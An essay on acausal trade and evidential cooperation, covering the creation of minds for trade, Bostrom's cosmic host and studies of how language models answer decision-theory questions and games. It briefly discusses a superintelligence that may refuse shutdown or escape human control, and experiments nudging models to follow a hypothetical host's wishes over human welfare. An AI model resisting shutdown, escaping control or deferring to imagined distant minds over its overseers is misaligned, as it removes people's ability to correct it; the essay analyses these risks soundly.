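Suppose someone values spending *x* on themselves and *g* on shared goods at

0.98 × ln *x* + 0.02 × ln *g*

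where ln is the natural logarithm. This person does best by spending 98 per cent of their money on themselves and 2 per cent on shared goods. If correlated agents match each dollar a million times over, the second term becomes 0.02 × ln(1,000,000*g*). But that equals 0.02 × ln *g* plus a constant, so the best split is still 98 to 2. The result is better by the person's own values, but the multiplier has given them no reason to create one more flourishing mind.

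Forethought expects linear values to matter more in the long run. Very rich people would soon have all the food and comfort they wanted, so any linear values they had would determine how they used the rest of their wealth. People with linear values might also come to own most of distant space, because they would be more willing to take risks to get more of it. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has observed how people behave with resources on that scale, and the behaviour we can observe looks more like fixed shares. The case for giving up copies is therefore weaker than the thousandfold gain suggests.

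Some minds would fund shared goods without any multiplier. Suppose a ruler with 100 galaxies needs only one to satisfy every private wish, and also cares very slightly about flourishing minds. The ruler will use one galaxy privately and give the other 99 to flourishing minds, even if nobody else's choices are correlated with the ruler's. So a civilisation that doubts acausal influence can still prefer to create minds whose private wants are limited.

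### Is a happy mind a shared good?

Forethought's example also assumes that everyone thinks it at least slightly good to create flourishing minds, and many people would deny this. Most of us believe that it is wrong to create a child who is certain to live in misery, but that nobody has a duty to create a child just because the child would be happy. Philosophers call these two beliefs together the procreation asymmetry. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

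It is hard to justify the view that we have a reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one. If a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, its future happiness seems to be a reason to create it. One answer is that a miserable child will exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who never exists has none. But a happy child who did exist would have something to be glad about, and this answer does not explain why complaints count and gladness does not.

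Johann Frick gave a more plausible answer in 2020 by comparing lives to promises. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make more promises just to keep them. Similarly, if we create someone, we have reason to make sure their life goes well, but this gives us no reason to create more people whose lives will go well. Creating a miserable person is like making a promise we know we will break.

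Large populations are a problem for any defender of the asymmetry. If a civilisation creates a billion people, a few will almost certainly be miserable. If misery counts against creating people and happiness counts for nothing, the civilisation should create nobody. Defenders can reply that the happy lives may help to justify the risk, but they then have to explain why those lives don't also give anyone a duty to take it.

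Christiano (2014) takes the opposite view in *The golden rule*, that we should treat other people's preferences for coming into existence as we would want others to treat ours. He acknowledges that it is unclear what to make of the preferences of people who do not exist and may never exist.

A trader needs to know what its partners believe, but doesn't have to decide who is right. Partners who accept the asymmetry gain nothing from additional happy minds, so they belong in *S* when the shared good is less misery, but not when it is more flourishing lives. Most people who reject the asymmetry also want less misery, so preventing misery may be a more widely shared aim than creating happiness.

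Finnveden's example of someone whose idea of a good future is peculiarly human also favours preventing suffering. In it, ten times as many agents share the person's concern about suffering as share that idea of a good future, but the average correlation with them is half as strong, so preventing suffering becomes five times as valuable. If the correlation were a twentieth as strong, the factor would be a half and the argument would favour creating good futures. Finnveden also weights agents by their power, since a concern shared by many weak civilisations may have little effect. He says he has thought less about this implication of ECL than about any other on his list. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the fivefold figure only illustrates the calculation.

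### Would a cosmic host want superintelligence?

Bostrom considers a different kind of mind, a superintelligence that would take charge of our region, and argues that the cosmic host might want us to build one. The host can have little influence here at present because humans know almost nothing about what it wants, mostly have no wish to comply, and are powerless beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the host's norms, understand any reasons for following them, and reshape the region accordingly.

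Bostrom considers the limiting case of a superintelligence that fully shares the host's aims. It would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, so creating it could do the host only limited harm. The host might still welcome a merely cooperative superintelligence as a trading partner, but might not welcome a quarrelsome one.

Bostrom thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about its specific goals. Cooperativeness depends partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on how easily it can satisfy its goals. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which suggests that human values are fairly easy to satisfy. An AI that wanted as much matter as possible would have no such preference, and would have more reason to fight over the other ninety-nine galaxies.

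Giving the AI a goal that is common in the host would not be enough. Suppose every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself. Another that wanted high reward for itself would be no use to them. They might prefer one that wanted the existing ones to get high reward.

Whether the argument favours AI systems that share human values depends on what other AI systems are like. If nearly all AI systems with goals their makers did not intend ended up with the same goal, and the host consisted mostly of such systems, it might welcome another one. If they ended up with different goals and all wanted vast resources, the host would probably prefer us to give our AI human values. Nobody knows which is the case, so the host's supposed wishes are a poor guide to which goals to give a superintelligence. They are a better guide to its character, since almost any group of powerful agents would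 prefer a newcomer that is easy to get along with.

Bostrom also suggests that the host would dislike delays that made it more likely that we would never build superintelligence. A six-month pause by a leading developer to check its safety mechanisms would worry the host less than a six-month worldwide ban, which might become permanent. Bostrom thinks the mere passage of time would matter comparatively little to the host, and finds it very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would produce one that the host liked better, so this does not show that the host would want us to hurry.

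A larger difficulty is that the reassuring limiting case assumes the civilisation has already managed the dangerous step of building a superintelligence that shares the host's aims. Such a superintelligence will shut itself down when it should, but one that fails to share those aims may refuse. A civilisation deciding whether to build one doesn't yet know which it will get. Bostrom's argument therefore gives it a reason to build a cooperative superintelligence if it can do so reliably, but very little reason to try if it can't.

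### What the new mind would want

Bostrom's argument starts from what others would gain from a new mind, but Bostrom and Shulman also ask how the mind itself would fare. They offer their propositions very tentatively. One is that if an AI can evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it will probably approve of having been created. Another is that nobody should create a mind whose life will probably be miserable, and that the mind's own approval would not change this. They also suggest that we should favour minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population or of other minds that come to exist, especially if the new minds will be powerful.

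The last of these fits Bostrom's preference for cooperative minds that are easily satisfied, but the other two rule out some minds that the host might like. A mind could be perfectly cooperative, want almost nothing and still suffer constantly, and its makers might have designed it to be grateful. Bostrom and Shulman include the rule against misery partly to guard against such engineered consent. They also warn that if employers wanted unusually compliant minds, one such mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass, with every copy agreeing to its treatment.

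Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that if distant civilisations consist largely of advanced digital minds, their opinion of us may depend strongly on how we treat early digital minds. Both authors see prudential and moral reasons to take this into account. Unless these civilisations later met us, they could know how we behaved only by predicting it. An agent using evidential decision theory has a further reason to treat weaker minds well, because its treatment of them is evidence about how stronger civilisations elsewhere treat minds like its own.

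The reasons that acausal trade gives for treating digital minds well mostly support what we should do anyway. Someone who treated digital minds well only to impress distant minds would have a reason to stop if they learned that no distant minds existed, even though a suffering digital mind would have the same claim to relief.

### Minds as currency

Suppose the Healers create a billion artists because the Artists want more art in the universe. The artists' lives could be excellent whatever led the Healers to create them, even though the Healers may seem to be using people as money. People have always had children for mixed reasons, including to please their own parents, and this isn't wrong if they love the children and look after them.

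The worry is more serious if the reason for creating these minds disappears. A century later, the Healers might decide that causal decision theory was right all along, or find evidence that the Artists never existed. They would then have no trading reason to go on supporting a billion people. The artists would still be alive, with plans and friendships, and would have the same claims on the Healers as before. A civilisation should therefore create minds for the sake of trade only if it is prepared to support them after it stops believing in the trade. This means the trade requires more than the initial effort of creating them.

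Trade could also reward creating more minds at the expense of their welfare. If the partners care how many artists exist but not how well they live, the way to please them with the fewest resources is to create many artists whose lives are barely worth living. ECL gives some protection, because a civilisation that does the minimum should expect correlated civilisations to do the minimum for it. But ECL protects the traders' interests, and the traders may not care about the artists' welfare at all.

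Designing minds to suit strangers also raises the question of who should choose a mind's values. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and making them a danger to humanity. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention the possibility that such systems are owed some autonomy in determining their own values. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not generally wrong to design an AI with specific motivations, though some ways of doing so may be wrong.

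These views are compatible if the mind can later reconsider what its makers gave it. Parents may raise a child to love music, but they should not make the child unable to love anything else. The Healers could create people with a talent for art and let them give up art. Some would choose other work, and the Healers would get less art. A civilisation that won't accept this loss really is treating the artists as currency.

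### When partners want something terrible

Forethought's arithmetic works just as well when what the owners all value is bad. Suppose a million owners each have a slight taste for seeing wrongdoers punished, so that they value a galaxy of simulated wrongdoers in torment a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own copies. If they all switch to the simulated wrongdoers, each again does a thousand times better by their own values. The calculation counts only those who own galaxies and leaves out the victims, so an agreement can benefit every party to it and still be monstrous.

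Forethought recognises that people might coordinate on excessive punishment, and that some might want nature reserves or nothingness, which it would regard as a waste. It expects the good cases to outweigh the bad ones, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That may be true of humans, but we have much less evidence about aliens' values. Coordination could also make a group a better target for threats to create suffering. Forethought thinks such threats wouldn't leave the group worse off overall by its own values, but they could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering.

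The most widely shared aim may not get the resources. Forethought describes a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone, and so would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, since 100 × 1 billion is ten times 1 × 10 billion. Civilisations could also form groups around narrower shared aims, and each group would create minds that suited its members.

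Digital minds also make it possible to manufacture agreement. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate this or change the rule of one person, one vote. Otherwise, someone who wanted a region full of their own copies could create billions of voters who wanted the same. Their private aim would then look like a shared one, and taxes meant for shared goods would pay for the copies.

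A civilisation can avoid the worst of these results by ruling out the creation of miserable minds before it considers any trade. The procreation asymmetry helps explain why this limit is not arbitrary. On that view, a happy mind's welfare does not require anyone to create it, so a civilisation can decide for other reasons, including the wishes of distant civilisations. A miserable mind's welfare is a strong reason against creating it, and a distant civilisation's wish for it to exist does not answer its complaint. A strict consequentialist might still allow the misery if it prevented much more elsewhere. But the misery would be certain, while the prevention would depend on a partner that may not exist, a correlation nobody has measured and a disputed decision theory.

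### Which policies change

Accepting ECL most changes how someone should use resources that would otherwise go to copies of themselves or other private projects. If their values are roughly linear and they think the multiplier is large, they should move most of those resources to things that many kinds of mind value. Oesterheld drew a similar conclusion in 2017 but warned that agents who care only about their private aims would lose from such a compromise. Someone with a fixed budget for shared goods should keep it the same size but may want to spend it differently. Reducing misery is probably a better use of it than creating more minds of a particular human type.

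The effect on AI design is smaller, because a civilisation already has good reasons to want AI systems that cooperate and are easy to satisfy. Acausal influence adds the interests of distant civilisations to those reasons. It should not lead anyone to build an AI they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

Compromise between the minds in a region doesn't depend on acausal influence. Bostrom and Shulman imagine digital minds that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, giving these minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because the total resources would be so vast. The ban on creating miserable minds and the duty to look after those who already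 exist don't depend on acausal influence either.

ECL might also make a civilisation slightly less anxious to fill its region with its own descendants. If humanity died out without leaving a dangerous AI behind, aliens might eventually settle some of the space that we would have used, and ECL gives us some reason to care about what they want. Finnveden estimates that about a third of the space we could reach first would otherwise stay empty. He also guesses that there is only a one-third chance that intelligent life would fail to evolve again on Earth. The expected share left empty is then

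⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 11 per cent

Someone who came to care about alien values as much as their own would still think preventing our extinction at least about a tenth as valuable as before. But if ECL gave a random alien's values half the weight of ours, which is about the most Finnveden expects, preventing our extinction would keep at least half its value, even if aliens were certain to settle every galaxy we would have settled.

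## Should a civilisation act on this now or leave it to its successors?

A civilisation can accept much of the case for acausal trade and still not act on it for centuries. Humanity has almost nothing to offer distant minds yet, but its successors, human or artificial, may control many galaxies.

### The case for waiting

Finnveden gives two reasons to think successors will be better placed to cooperate. They will know much more about what other civilisations value, and they will be deciding what to do with a large part of the universe, which is the decision distant minds would most want to influence. Finnveden is therefore inclined to let later generations decide most questions about what humanity should eventually do.

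Knowing what distant minds value could make acting on their behalf much more effective. Suppose the Healers can make ten kinds of art for the Artists, who value only one of them. If the right kind is worth 100 units, a random guess is worth 10 on average. Successors who knew which kind the Artists value would produce 100 units with the same effort.

Waiting would lose little by comparison. On Ord's figures, a century's delay would put about 300 galaxies out of reach, a tiny fraction of those still reachable.

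### How learning can reduce influence

Deciding whether to wait is difficult because knowledge can harm as well as help. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can influence only what it has not yet learned. Finnveden adds that learning can harm agents under every decision theory formalised so far.

Suppose the Healers think it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent of civilisations help strangers, and regard themselves as a typical civilisation. If they help, they should expect 82 per cent of the others to help, compared with 18 per cent if they refuse, a difference of 64 percentage points.

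Now suppose the Healers first run simulations of other civilisations and become 99 per cent sure of the higher figure. They should then expect about 90 per cent to help if they help and 83 per cent if they refuse, a difference of less than 7 percentage points. The difference would be just as small if they had become equally sure of the lower figure. Giving up 1 unit in the hope of receiving 10 had an expected return of 6.4 units before the research, but only about 0.7 afterwards, so the Healers would keep their unit. Similar civilisations may do the same research and lose their reason to help too.

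Learning about one's own position can have the same effect. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining power. Suppose that exactly one of them will, and that the winner can produce either 10 units for their own aims or 8 for each person's aims. If they choose alike before they know who will win, sharing gives each of them 8 units, while keeping everything gives each an expected 5. Once Alice learns that she has won, sharing gives her 8 and keeping everything gives her 10.

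The knowledge that makes successors better at helping distant minds may also remove their reason to help, which weakens the case for waiting. For example, successors who discover that nine tenths of civilisations already share their values have much less to gain from trade. Bostrom similarly suggests that some self-interested reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed humanity would no longer have.

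Other kinds of research are safer. Finnveden shows that two agents with the same beliefs and opportunities will both gather evidence about whether their choices are correlated strongly enough to make a deal worthwhile, if gathering it takes few enough resources. This result assumes that neither can predict or observe the other's choice.

When influence runs in only one direction, it is less obvious which evidence would be most useful. Suppose Alice may influence Bob, Bob may influence Carol, and Carol may influence Alice. Each link has a 50 per cent chance of being complete and is otherwise absent. Each of them can pay $1 to give $3 to one of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, who may influence her. Without further research, this policy is worth 50 cents to Alice.

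For 10 cents, Alice can find out whether she influences Bob, and send money only if she does. But if Bob follows the same policy, he will often discover that he does not influence Carol and will keep his money, so the value to Alice falls to 15 cents. If she instead finds out whether Carol influences her, the value rises to 90 cents, because Bob will then send her money whenever she influences him. Finnveden finds this puzzling, but it suggests that a civilisation should investigate who can influence it before asking whom it can influence.

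A civilisation might try to preserve its influence by binding its successors. According to Finnveden, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would want its successor to help the minds that the agent was correlated with when it chose the successor. A successor reasoning afresh would instead help the minds that its own choices were correlated with, which could be different. Finnveden does not know exactly how to design a successor that avoids this problem.

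Binding successors is also risky, because a civilisation that commits in a hurry, perhaps for fear that others will commit first, may be unable to correct a mistake. Finnveden suggests that it might be wise to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. This would mean acting now, but it would leave the larger decision open.

### Could successors lose the chance?

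Some supporters of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) argued in 2024 that the matter may be urgent because later generations might never get to make the decision properly. This could happen if people build a powerful AI with goals they did not intend, if they keep control of an AI but forbid it to consider ECL, or if they give it the right goals but fail to prevent serious errors when it starts to reason about distant minds.

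These supporters also argue that trying to make future AI systems cooperative is a way of cooperating. A civilisation that makes a genuine effort has evidence that similar civilisations do the same, and it benefits from those that succeed even if its own attempt fails.

The urgency of acting now depends on whether successors would reach the same view anyway. If there is an 80 per cent chance that any competent successor will settle on the right decision theory, early work on that theory can help only in the other 20 per cent of cases. It could also take people away from making AI systems safe, which would do more harm than good if an unsafe system ended the civilisation.

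The most direct plan would be to give AI systems a decision theory that recommends ECL. Wei Dai replied that decision theory has too many open problems for anyone to do this with confidence in the time available. Dai would prefer to make AI systems competent at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make highly consequential choices. One supporter agreed with much of this and admitted they had no exciting ideas about what to do instead.

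One difficulty with Dai's alternative is that the philosophical competence of AI systems may lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science, a possibility Dai discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* According to the AI company Anthropic, this could happen because training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof. Decision theory is largely such a task. Dai's caution still seems right, since an AI that can revise a poor theory is safer than one that can't, but it means people have to work on AI's philosophical competence now.

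### Would a cosmic host mind a delay?

If the successors will be superintelligent AI systems, a civilisation that leaves the decision to them still has to decide how soon to build them. Bostrom thinks the cosmic host would mind a delay mainly if it might become permanent, but whether he is right depends on how much else the delay would change.

A delay of a century matters little in itself because it is negligible on an astronomical scale, though a host that cared about people alive today would have to consider the roughly 60 million who die each year. Delay could also make the superintelligence we build better or worse. It might give researchers time to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, but it might also let computing power accumulate, so that progress was more explosive when it resumed.

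Bostrom thinks most delays would make permanent failure more likely. New weapons could cause human extinction in the meantime. Governments could use AI to censor dissent and detect disloyal thoughts, and so lock a society into one ideology forever. He allows that delay could instead make permanent failure less likely, since a race to build superintelligence could lead to a war that destroys civilisation.

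The host would worry less about a pause by a leading developer than about a worldwide ban of the same length, because the developer's competitors will eventually catch up, which tends to limit how long the pause lasts. Public hostility may harden during a ban, and the agencies enforcing the ban may gain power and an interest in extending it.

The host might still favour some open-ended pauses. Suppose it values a cooperative superintelligence at 1, a quarrelsome one at −1 and none at 0, and that a pause would raise the chance that ours is cooperative from 60 to 70 per cent. To the host, building one immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and building one after the pause is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. It should therefore favour the pause unless the pause creates more than a 50 per cent chance that we never build one. If it valued a quarrelsome superintelligence at 0 instead, that limit would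 fall to about 14 per cent.

Nobody knows which of these valuations is closer to a real host's, or whether there is a host at all. The ordinary reasons for caution are much better supported. People can end an unnecessary pause, though perhaps not easily, but they may be unable to undo the release of a superintelligence that escapes their control. A guess about a host's impatience is too weak a reason to accept that risk.

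### How AI models answer questions about decision theory

If artificial minds are to make these decisions, it would help to know how they reason about them. In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to the research group Epoch AI, the present version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test ability and have objectively correct answers, 40 per cent of which can be got by guessing. The other 130 have no correct answers and test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

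*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts that the 2024 study found more capable models were more likely to take one box. Anthropic found a similar trend when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In later results, the correlation between ability on the dataset and rejection of causal decision theory (CDT) was 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, but they may also have learned to reject it from internet forums where taking one box is popular.

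A model can reject CDT without accepting EDT. The models that *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both choices, and so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the dataset contains very few problems like the smoking lesion and only a few that separate EDT from updateless theories. High scores for EDT therefore mostly show that a model rejects CDT. The difference matters for acausal trade because FDT allows it with fewer partners than EDT does.

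Training can also change a model's answers. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Kimi K2.6 played against its own double, and the experimenters reinforced the attempts that scored above their group's average. In groups that contained both cooperation and defection, these were always the defections. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

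After training, Kimi's answers depended on how the question was worded. When experimenters asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with one's twin, Kimi agreed 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong, where many people favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never agreed, before or after training. A single stated answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable view.

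### How models behave in games

Games provide somewhat better evidence, because a model has to act on its reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran ten trials at each of eleven levels. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

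Six models never cooperated when the score was 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as a follower of evidential decision theory might. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials when the score was 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

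These models may have responded more to the mention of similarity than to evidence of it. Three of them cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is discouraging for a scheme that depends on vast numbers of participants.

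*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of the same model could partly exploit their shared identity when they needed to make the same choice, but not when they needed to make different ones. Distant civilisations would need to make different choices whenever they had to divide up work without communicating.

### Attitudes to cosmic norms

An experiment from March 2026, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested whether instructions could make AI models favour the wishes of a cosmic host. It had models write "constitutions", or statements of principle, for a superintelligence. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates took part in the drafting, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the host. One constitution put the probability that the host exists at 10 per cent, and another put it at 90 per cent.

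Models then read a constitution and responded to 30 invented scenarios, usually three times each. In each scenario they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering, or follow the host's presumed wishes. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro followed the host's presumed wishes 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 11 per cent for the GPT models and 3 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, while the 10 per cent constitution lowered it by 15 points. Under the 90 per cent constitution, Claude Opus 4.6's figure rose by only 3 points and GPT-5.1's fell.

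Another constitution left out aliens and simulations but kept the idea of choosing a policy that similar agents could share. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, more than the cosmic version had. This might mean the model was following the decision theory and not merely reacting to cosmic language. However, this constitution also left out the rule giving priority to preventing suffering, which may have made it easier to choose the host.

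Models also answered attitude questions from Oesterheld's dataset. Under the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards EDT and Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12, yet Opus's choices in the scenarios moved only 4 points towards the host. A model can therefore give more evidential answers in one test without changing its choices much in another. Gemini 3 Pro also appeared to misread the 10 per cent constitution in a discussion between three models, treating it as if it gave 90 per cent even after the others quoted the text.

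AI models generated the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth. Three runs are too few to measure small shifts. The author could not tell whether the models were reasoning about the host or matching familiar phrases, and suggests repeating the test with a constitution of similar length and structure but scrambled content. Even a clear result would only cover choices in stories, where a model gives up nothing by siding with the host. It might choose differently if it controlled real resources.

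How easily these attitudes changed may be the most important finding for a civilisation thinking of waiting. Kimi's views shifted after a short course of training on a simple game, and models from different companies responded differently to the same constitution. A civilisation could safely leave the subject to more capable successors if greater ability reliably led to one decision theory, but these results suggest it may not. Developers may already be shaping their successors' views on cooperation with distant minds without having decided what those views should be.
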